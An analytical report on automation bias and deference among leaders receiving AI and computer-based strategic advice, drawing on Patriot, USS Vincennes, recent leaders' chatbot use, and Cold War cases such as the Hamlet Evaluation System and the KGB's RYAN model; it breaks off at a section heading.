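# Automation bias and deference among senior leaders receiving AI strategic advice

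## What is automation bias, and what does deference mean for a leader?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since studied it in doctors, drivers and air-defence crews. Heads of government, generals and their staffs have begun asking AI systems about war, diplomacy and crises, mainly using large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is hard to tell whether they are likely to rely on the answers too much, because most of the evidence comes from people with very different jobs, and because "too much" is easier to define for identifying a blip on a radar screen than for a decision about war.

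In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave automation bias its best-known definition: people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so on this account the fault is that people stop looking for themselves. Kate Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2012, described a tendency "to over-rely on automation". *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with cadets at the US military academy at West Point, merges the two definitions, but they differ. Mosier and Skitka describe a habit of not looking, which can be justified if the system is good enough. Goddard and colleagues describe a result, over-reliance, which has to be judged against the system's accuracy.

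Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to work by Mosier quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart trace in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need. An omission error is failing to act because a system gave no alert. Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, wrote after trying its Autopilot in 2016 that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts this and a crash a few weeks later, in which a driver watching a film died because Autopilot had failed to tell a white trailer from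 a bright sky.

### Neighbouring ideas

Complacency is the concept most closely related to automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* distinguishes the two in a hospital setting. A clinician with automation bias accepts a particular piece of guidance and stops looking for confirmation, while a complacent one misses errors because the system has usually been reliable, several other tasks are pressing and the shift is nearly over. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat them as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction still has some use for a head of government, because complacency presupposes a duty to monitor a machine, which presidents seldom have.

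Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. Kahn and colleagues point out that low automation bias does not imply high aversion, because someone may be using the system about as much as it merits. This is calibrated reliance, which means following advice as often as its accuracy on that kind of question justifies.

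Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They tend to occur together, but a commander with no time may rely on a system she distrusts. *Automated decision aids* reports an experiment and models each choice as a running tally of evidence that triggers a decision once it is high enough. Participants treated an unreliable aid's output as advice to consider before making up their own minds. They added a reliable aid's output directly to the tally, and those who said they trusted the aid did this more.

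Delegation means handing over the task itself, and it can be sensible. The US Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this case to argue that direct human control is sometimes more dangerous. Deference means adopting an adviser's judgement in place of one's own assessment of the reasons. A prime minister who asks an AI system whether a rival is bluffing, accepts its answer and then signs the order herself has deferred completely on the question that mattered, even though she delegated nothing. Her deference may be justified, as it is when leaders defer to seismologists about whether a tremor was a nuclear test. Deference is excessive when the adviser is not reliable enough on that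 kind of question to justify it.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US units fired Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defence system, in eleven engagements. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) calls it unacceptable that 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to explain what had gone wrong.

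The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, apparently heading straight for them. They sent the identification signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Tornado's transponder had failed without its crew knowing. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. But the board of inquiry also blamed doctrine and training, which had taught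 crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The F/A-18 case fits the label less well. After the Tornado accident, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system, still in automatic mode, could fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile at the track's location and locked on to the fighter. The officer had certainly accepted a false track, but his fatal mistake was misjudging what the system would do next,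 which engineers call mode confusion. The safeguard adopted after the first accident had helped create the conditions for that mistake.

How far a crew should rely on a system depends on where it is used as well as on how well it is built, so Patriot's record of nine out of eleven does not settle whether its crews relied on it too much. They had reason to act fast, because a crew that hesitates under a real missile attack may die. But the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the thirty days in which Iraq fired those nine missiles. Friendly objects in the sky outnumbered hostile ones by more than 4,000 to one, so software that mislabelled one sortie in every 4,500 would raise as many false alarms as true ones. Around sixty Patriot units were watching, so there were millions of opportunities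 for error. In a mass missile attack, which suits such a largely automatic design, a crew could have trusted the same software with the same error rate almost blindly.

A bad outcome doesn't prove over-reliance by itself, since even a perfectly calibrated person who follows good advice will sometimes be led into error. Hawley found that the Army knew from operational tests that the Patriot system misclassified tracks, but this knowledge had not reached the crews' training. That is better evidence of bias than the outcome. He traces the operators' automation bias to designers, trainers and commanders years earlier, and to a culture of "trusting the system without question".

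### USS Vincennes, 1988

Writers on military AI often contrast Patriot with the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed some 290 people. It carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system at the time. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew failed to recognise this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further and write that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion.

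The Navy's own inquiry does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which people had to do themselves. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing continuously and transmitting a Mode III transponder code, which civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can also transmit Mode III, so the code could not establish that the plane was civilian. An operator had initially entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy".

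The data were right, but the crew misunderstood the situation. A sailor working a separate identification console left its listening gate pointed at the Iranian airfield for almost ninety seconds after the airliner had moved away. The console picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. A second sailor then kept calling out, with growing agitation, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, while the readout at his own station showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that people unconsciously distort evidence to fit a story they already have in mind. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his operators. Captain William Rogers, busy with the gunboats,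 never looked at the altitude data either, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. In the same document, General George Crist of US Central Command thought the false altitude may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue.

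A later account makes it less certain that the computer played no part in the error. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical branch, says that Rogers asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet far away. He was told that the contact was descending at 450 knots, which was true of that jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out one kind of track mix-up and thought it more likely that a sailor had misread his display or that others had mistaken ranges for altitudes. But its timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at the critical time, when the track was 110 miles away and moving at 448 knots, so Cox's account is at least possible.

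The contrast between the Patriot and Vincennes cases therefore holds only in a weaker form. Patriot crews relied too much on a machine's classification, while the crew of the Vincennes believed confident colleagues over accurate machine data. The Vincennes error looks more like excessive deference to colleagues. It was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis made no recommendation for anyone to reject.

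Two officers who were not on the ship were closer to a leader's position than anyone at a console. Cox writes that the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the contact to be an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, must know more. The 1988 inquiry records only that he considered it no threat. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, had no live data link and could not check what the Vincennes told him. He agreed to the engagement provided the ship gave a warning first. The US Department of Defense inquiry lists his confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis among his reasons. Less, the most senior man involved, was thus relying in part on the reputation of a system whose data he could not see, and those data contradicted the report he had been given.

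### From the operator's task to the leader's decision

The question Less faced, whether the aircraft was an F-14, had a factual answer. When leaders decide whether to go to war or use military force, which scholars call a resort-to-force decision, over-reliance is harder to detect than in an operator's task and, in some respects, harder to define.

Such decisions are rare, and a president may face only a handful of comparable crises in a term. Patriot units, by contrast, fired in eleven engagements in a month, and testers could run the system against thousands of tracks. An adviser that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting three calls in a row right, so a short run of good calls is very weak evidence for how far to follow the next one.

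Leaders find out late, if at all, whether strategic advice was good. Investigators could replay the Vincennes tapes second by second, but nobody can rerun a crisis with the other option chosen. John F. Kennedy chose a blockade of Cuba over air strikes in 1962 and the crisis ended peacefully, but people still argue about what air strikes would have done and how good the advice was on both sides.

The adversary's reactions also complicate the operator's task, since, as Crowe noted, an attacker can transmit a civilian code as camouflage. In strategy, these reactions are most of the problem. The other government is trying to work out what its opponent will do, and if it knows or guesses which AI system that opponent consults, it can plan around the likely advice or feed the system misleading signals. The system's accuracy in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis.

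AI strategic advice can involve values as well as facts. An AI system's estimate that a blockade carries a one-in-ten risk of war can be accurate or inaccurate. Automation bias is defined by accuracy, so it applies to this estimate. A recommendation to accept that risk for the sake of an ally cannot be accurate or inaccurate in the same sense, because it depends on a judgement about what the ally is worth. The recommendation raises the question of deference, and a leader who adopts it whole also adopts somebody else's weighting of lives, alliances and reputation, possibly without noticing.

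Leaders also often receive a system's output through their staff. Even on one ship, within seven minutes, information passed through several people before it reached the captain. In a government it passes through many more, and those who saw the system's output may not be present when the leader decides.

Some of the differences favor the leader. A head of government usually has more than a minute to decide, can ask for a second opinion and has advisers who disagree with one another. These are protections, though time alone is a weak one. Nobody at the British Post Office was making decisions in combat, but it trusted a faulty accounting system against substantial evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita count this as automation bias in an institution.

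### Three routes of influence

AI advice can reach a leader by more than one path, and the paths call for different evidence.

The leader may ask a system directly. This case is the most like the experiments, in which one person receives one piece of advice and can accept or reject it. Unlike a Patriot console, a language model gives reasons along with its verdict, in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Automation bias does occur with language models, at least among doctors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a model's wrong answers swayed physicians' diagnoses.

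When staff use an AI system to prepare advice, the leader may not know that a model drafted any of what she hears from a colleague, reads in a memo or sees in a list of options. If she doesn't know, she has no reason to apply any scepticism she has towards machines, and if she defers, she believes she is deferring to her staff, much as Rogers did. Whether the reliance is excessive then depends on what the staff checked, so a study that measures only the leader's attitude to AI will not detect the problem.

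A system may also determine what the leader notices at all. Software that ranks incoming reports, flags unusual troop movements or decides which items reach the morning briefing does this without offering advice to accept or reject. Its characteristic failure is the omission error, in which the leader misses something because the system never raised it. The usual laboratory measure, weight of advice, is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It cannot detect this influence, because the system's selection has already shaped the first estimate. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before anyone takes it, does not address this influence either, because the person can approve or refuse only what the system has brought forward.

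## How do leaders use AI advice today?

Several heads of government and generals have said they consult chatbots, and unnamed officials have described President Trump doing so weeks before a military operation. In nearly all of these cases, the leader asked the system personally. Armed forces use AI on a much larger scale, but officials describe the programmes and seldom reveal which AI outputs reached a commander. None of the cases offers good evidence that an AI system's answer changed a leader's decision to use force.

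### Trump and Grok

In December 2025, Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk. The meeting stayed secret until the following October, when *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME article based on an interview with the president, revealed it. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes the account of the meeting to an official who was in the room.

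Trump's questions were about his presidency and legacy, but at least one concerned a possible military operation. While he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official quoted in a TIME passage that *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. The next month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious", though that is TIME's word and may not be the one Trump used.

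The news agency AFP points out in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence shows Grok's answer determined the operation. The order came within weeks of the conversation, so the answer may have influenced the president. It is just as possible that he had already made up his mind, since he was already using force against Venezuelan targets. The reported exchange doesn't establish whether he passed the answer on to anyone planning the mission, how it compared with what his intelligence agencies were telling him, or whether he deferred to Grok or simply liked what he heard.

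The question also covered only a small part of the decision. A president weighing such a raid also has to consider whether it will succeed, whether it is lawful, who will govern afterwards and how many deaths the result is worth. A correct forecast of celebrations does not resolve any of these questions, but it can still influence the decision, because a leader who expects cheering crowds may worry less about the rest.

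Trump's reported reaction afterwards is more worrying than Grok's answer. Grok had predicted that many people, in a country of tens of millions, would be glad to see a deeply unpopular ruler go. That forecast could hardly fail, and a regular reader of foreign news would have made it too, so its success was almost no evidence of how well Grok would answer a hard question, such as whether a rival government would back down. If Trump did conclude from it that Grok was ingenious, he has a poor reason to rely on it more next time. His reaction is also the least certain part of the story, because it rests on unnamed officials' impressions of his state of mind.

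Trump has confirmed only that he uses AI. When reporters on Air Force One asked about his personal use in September 2026, he answered, "I use AI. Yes, I do." When they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026) notes in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that this doesn't indicate whether he consults chatbots on policy. House Democrats have demanded that he preserve his chatbot records, but for now the public account of what Trump asked Grok and how it answered depends on officials' recollections, which TIME published about nine months after the meeting.

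### Other leaders who ask directly

In October 2026, South Korea abolished its prosecutors' office and set up two new agencies, a Prosecution Service and a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both agencies to attend cabinet meetings. Critics objected that agencies that may have to investigate the government should keep their distance from it. On 21 October, Lee turned to Google's chatbot Gemini to defend his plan, according to *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026). He posted its answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer called the case for excluding the two chiefs unconstitutional and sophistry, according to *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라* (김, 2026), a report on the opposition's response.

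Lee's office said the next day that he had used Gemini to check what the law provides and had not asked an AI how to govern. His spokesman added that Lee had not found the argument through Gemini, since he had made it openly in cabinet on 13 October, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*). The order of events supports the spokesman, as Lee had been telling agency heads to attend cabinet since late 2025, and the head of the investigation agency had already sat in on a meeting the day before the post. Lee used Gemini's answer to support his side of a public argument, and it almost certainly did not produce the decision.

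The claim that Lee was only checking facts is weaker. The statutes can settle whether the president may invite an agency head, but whether he should is a matter of political convention, and the convention was strong. The prosecutor general never attended cabinet in the 25 years from 2000, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. The answer Lee posted covered both questions and also passed judgement on his opponents. Others who worded the question differently got different answers from Gemini. Chosun Ilbo asked whether the practice was right and was told that such attendance was unusual and that, in principle, these officials do not attend. Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, got a warning that the president's argument could threaten the agencies' neutrality, and she accused Lee of framing his question to get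 the reply he wanted. Lee knew that Gemini had limits, having told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in April that its answers sometimes miss the question.

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson described a more cautious habit in August 2025, when he told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he did not enter sensitive information. Kristersson named no decision that a chatbot had changed. Someone seeking a second opinion already has a view, and a leader who asks for the case against that view is less exposed to automation bias than one who starts with the chatbot. His exposure also depends on how he responds when the chatbot agrees with him.

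US Senator Tommy Tuberville told the Washington Post in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes, as Han recounts. No decision depends on any one of these conversations. But someone who learns a subject from a chatbot has no earlier estimate of his own to compare with its answers, and he may later remember what it told him as his own background knowledge.

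Of the leaders who have spoken publicly about using AI, Major General William Taylor was the closest to a possible war. He was commanding the US Eighth Army in South Korea when he told reporters at an army conference in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become "really close". He said he wanted to make better decisions at the right moment, and that he was working with the chatbot on models of decision-making. In his published remarks, he named no operational decision that it had shaped. Using a chatbot to prepare for decisions in general is much milder than asking it whether to fire, but a commander who practises with one every week may well turn to it in a crisis.

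The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in making AI advice official. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. It remains unclear whether the system has started in this role, or how much weight ministers give to its advice. An advisory member has no vote, so ministers would still make the decisions. But they would all receive advice from the same system at the same time, and so would the boards below them, which could make one system's error look like agreement among several institutions.

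### An AI adviser for generals

The US Army War College has tried out an AI adviser on senior officers. William Barry, the professor who developed the system over ten years, and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox describe it in the college's online journal, War Room (2024), as a hybrid of machine learning and language processing. They distinguish it from ordinary generative chatbots, which they say cannot recommend harming people, whereas the college trained its adviser to help senior leaders apply violence.

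In one wargame, an AI adviser advised 23 two-star generals on how to allocate resources during a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One participant asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive in a column from a port to its objective, with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The adviser calculated about six hours and, unprompted, recommended several ways to make the movement easier. A Marine Corps officer then proposed a change to the plan.

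This is the clearest account of AI advice changing what a group of senior officers proposed, although it happened in an exercise. Any staff officer could have checked the travel time with arithmetic. The recommendations were harder to check, and they may have seemed more credible because they came in the same reply as the calculation. Barry and Wilcox present the episode as an example of insight from human-machine teamwork, and it may have been one. But they don't report whether the change improved the plan, whether anyone verified the six-hour figure, or how the generals would have reacted to a wrong one. Without that information, we can't tell whether the officers relied on the AI too much, too little or about the right amount.

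Barry also took the system into a War College seminar for 41 hours of teaching. At first he kept it hidden behind a laptop screen and consulted it privately to answer questions. Students complained that this was "unfair", and by the third lesson they insisted on seeing it. In the sixth, the faculty instructor asked it for the day's three main points and started copying them on to the whiteboard. When it had finished, the instructor realised that it had left out two principles and that one point needed clarifying. He caught these gaps because he knew the course. A general is most tempted to ask for such help in the middle of a crisis, but if the question is about an unfamiliar country, he lacks the knowledge to check the answer.

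### Staff work and the Iran war

The early lessons of that seminar resemble the staff route, because Barry passed on a hidden system's answers, but the students knew that Barry was getting help. Barry and Wilcox intend their adviser mainly for staff planners, who would have less reason to say they were using it. Their main example is a group of six planners at the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The commanding general wanted options for placing troops on NATO's eastern flank, and the planners sometimes had only a map and their own experience. In future, Barry and Wilcox write, planners could discuss the risk of escalation with the AI and get "instantaneous and authoritative assessments". The general might then see only the finished options.

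By 2026 the US military was using a commercial language model in war. The US government disclosed this in a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI's data centre near Memphis pollutes the air illegally. In June the government filed a defence of the site's gas turbines that included a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Fields (2026), in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, quotes Stanley's claim that a government version of Grok had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Stanley also stated that Grok was in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, as AFP reported in Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

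Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. No senior commander could have examined the evidence for each at that pace. But staffs can prepare target lists long before a war starts, so people may have made the decisions more slowly than forces carried them out. Stanley's word "enabled" also leaves open how many of those targets the forces would have hit without Grok. He was arguing for keeping a data centre running, so he had a reason to present the model as indispensable.

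In the same statement, Stanley listed less dramatic tasks that Grok could support, which are more relevant to deference. They included military planning, combining and writing reports, and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", which means studying the enemy's deployments from the enemy's side. Condensing many reports into one is staff work, and a model's summary can go up the chain of command under an officer's name. A targeting programme belongs at least partly to the third route, because it helps determine which objects people consider at all. Stanley's list shows that AI-supported information could reach senior commanders by both routes, but not which reports they read, what those reports said, or whether any commander changed course because of them.

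Members of Congress have cited an AI-assisted intelligence error about a Chinese ship and allegations that overreliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. The Korea Times notes that neither case establishes that Grok played a role.

Militaries outside the United States are probably trying AI advice too. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* quotes researchers who write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision-support systems in their command structures. These systems give information or recommendations to a person, who still makes the decision. The American examples are better documented partly because American courts, reporters and legislators can get some of the facts made public, so the shortage of Chinese and Russian cases doesn't show that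 their commanders use AI less.

### Why public reports miss staff use

Leaders can disclose their own use of AI, but they often can't disclose their staff's use, because aides may not mention it and a finished briefing need not show that AI was involved. Staff who ask a model to shorten a long cable may not even count that as taking AI advice, although the cuts determine which of the cable's doubts remain.

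Staff use of AI can come to light by accident. The staff of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, sent out a summary of an amendment to a defence bill that still contained text generated by Anthropic's model Claude. Luna defended their use of AI. More careful proofreading would have hidden it, as presumably happens with many other documents, though nobody knows how many.

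Record-keeping is getting weaker in the US government, the one that reporters have examined most closely. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act, the law that makes a president's papers public property, unconstitutional. White House staff now have to keep a text message only if it is the "sole record of official decision-making", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). That rule concerns text messages, but an aide who may delete a message about a decision is unlikely to archive the chatbot session that came before it. A White House official has told Politico that the administration preserves every record the law requires, but it interprets the law more narrowly than its predecessors did.

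Secrecy also hides much of how leaders use AI advice, since the staff work most directly related to war is classified. The Grok statement became public because the government needed it in a lawsuit over turbines. Without that lawsuit, outsiders might know much less about what the model did in Iran.

Politicians who are open about using AI are also criticised for it, which gives other leaders and their aides a reason to say nothing. After Lee's post, the chairman of a small opposition party, Lee Ki-in, mocked him for "copy-and-paste" government and asked where his advisers had gone. In Sweden, the AI researcher Virginia Dignum responded to Kristersson's remarks by pointing out that voters had not elected ChatGPT. Trump declined to explain what he does with AI, which left his critics with less to criticise.

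All this skews the known cases towards direct use, and towards leaders who like to talk about technology. A president questioning a chatbot also makes a better news story than an analyst using one to sort overnight reports. The number of published cases therefore doesn't show how common each route is. Staff use may already be the most common of the three, because every minister and general has many people writing for them, and those people have more time to ask a chatbot than the leader does.

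## What did leaders do with earlier computer-based advice?

Governments were turning judgements about war into computer output decades before chatbots, and enough of their files are now open to trace some of it to their leaders. During the Vietnam War, the US military computerised monthly reports on the countryside. A decade later the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength. The Pentagon's war games on Vietnam are a useful comparison because their warnings came from people rather than a computer, and had little effect on policy. None of these cases offers good evidence that a leader gave up a view because of a system's output. Leaders' existing beliefs seem to have mattered more in determining which output received attention.

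### The Hamlet Evaluation System

American officials wanted to know who controlled South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village, so that they could judge whether they were winning the war. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had used quantitative methods to help turn Ford around. According to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military measures progress in war, he believed that data from the ground could precisely measure progress in Vietnam too. At his request, the US mission in Saigon introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967.

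Every month, the American adviser in each district rated every hamlet against standard criteria for its military, political, economic and social condition. Advisory staff in the province reviewed his ratings and sent them to Saigon, where the military command used a computer to add up hamlets and their populations by district, province and country. The adviser had already made the difficult judgements, such as whether a quiet hamlet was safe, though he might speak little Vietnamese and have no transport to some of the hamlets he rated. Officials in Washington who wondered whether to trust the system therefore had more reason to question the advisers' ratings than the computer.

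The Army hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the ratings. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited forty district advisory teams from August 1967 and sent Saigon University students to interview people in the hamlets. They compared the advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and their own analysts. They judged the system basically sound for areas from the whole country down to a single district. It was reasonably reliable on security trends and less clearly so on development, and some ratings for individual hamlets were questionable. Advisers who knew Vietnamese gave more reliable ratings overall, as did those in districts that also had a civilian adviser.

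"Reliable" here means only that different observers agreed. Pool and colleagues said they were not testing validity, or whether the ratings were true, because nobody had an independent measure of pacification to compare them with. An adviser and a visiting analyst might agree that a hamlet is secure because nobody is shooting there, but both would be wrong if it were quiet because the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, already ran it.

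A hamlet's rating could also look like a grade for the adviser responsible for it, which gave him a reason to report progress. The study found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings or that ratings drifted upwards during a tour of duty. However, advisers made the most changes early and midway through their tours, which suggests that some changes on the chart reflected an adviser's changing opinion. Pool and colleagues proposed that advisers mark such changes with an asterisk so that readers would not mistake them for events in the hamlet. They also urged the Army to reward candour instead of progress, and to stop provincial headquarters from pressing advisers over their ratings.

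Historians know less about how officials in Washington used the figures than about how they were produced in Saigon. Mushen and Schroden describe the system as one of McNamara's three main ways of measuring progress, along with body counts and a series of analytical reports on South-East Asia. They judge the whole effort highly unreliable because it left out qualitative judgement and ignored how much conditions varied from place to place. By the end of the war, they write, political and military leaders had dismissed it as "invalid and useless". McNamara relied on the system for about a year and left office before the first full test of it, the contractor's study, appeared in May 1968.

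The leaders embraced the data too early and may later have been too dismissive of it. Outside observers had broadly confirmed the security trends, so a government that discarded them along with the body counts may have lost useful information. Nobody established whether the trends were accurate as well as reliable, so it is unclear whether rejecting them was algorithm aversion.

Similar problems recurred in later wars. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a RAND Corporation study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, finds weaknesses in centralised, quantitative assessment and proposes an alternative that keeps local context. Mushen and Schroden add that some recent commanders have chosen measures to fit the message they wanted to send to politicians and the public. They also observe that leaders demand more assessment when progress is hard to see. The figures are also hard to check at those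 times.

### The KGB's computer model

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest official American account of the Soviet programme RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The US government declassified most of the review in 2015. According to the review, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, in the late 1970s that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. The Politburo approved one, and it went into operation in 1979.

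The model used 40,000 weighted items of data. They reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

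- At 70, the Soviet Union would have a desirable margin of safety.
- At 60, it would be safe from an American first strike.
- Below 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The declassified text also contains a statement, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans, or that the Politburo had based contingency plans on its results.

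The score was Soviet power divided by American power, multiplied by 100. A score of 60 would drop to 45 if American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same. The score did not measure whether the Americans wanted to attack, so KGB analysts relied on their own assumption that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike first. Factors that decided a war lasting several years may also be a poor guide to one that missiles could decide within hours.

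The gloomy result had some basis. American intelligence simulations that approximated the Soviet model suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. A Soviet leader could reasonably have concluded from this that his forces were vulnerable, but not that an attack was coming.

The Politburo reportedly received results from the model every month. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that Politburo members found the results persuasive, since almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and the model supposedly quantified a confusing balance. This was a guess, and the Board admitted that it was "not clear" how far the model drove the Politburo's thinking.

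### How Moscow got the signs it asked for

RYAN also involved a worldwide search for signs of an attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. He ordered a special institute to decide by November what officers abroad should look for. Some officers thought the haste produced poor instructions. The lists eventually included movements of gold on Wall Street, sales or transfers of rare paintings, and activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

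None of the officers who wrote political reports at the KGB's London station believed that an attack was imminent, but they reported signs of one anyway. Moscow wanted to hear about blood drives, so the station reported a news story about a local campaign for blood donors. In March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise-missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. KGB field reports normally left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that the news came from the press. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA monograph by Benjamin Fischer, adds that the KGB abandoned its usual caution and tradecraft when collecting intelligence for RYAN.

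Even accurate reports could mislead. Blood drives also take place in peacetime, so one is evidence of war only to the extent that they become more common before a war. An officer who reports each drive he hears about, without saying how many are usual, gives his headquarters almost no information, however many reports he sends. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious.

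### Did RYAN bring the superpowers close to war?

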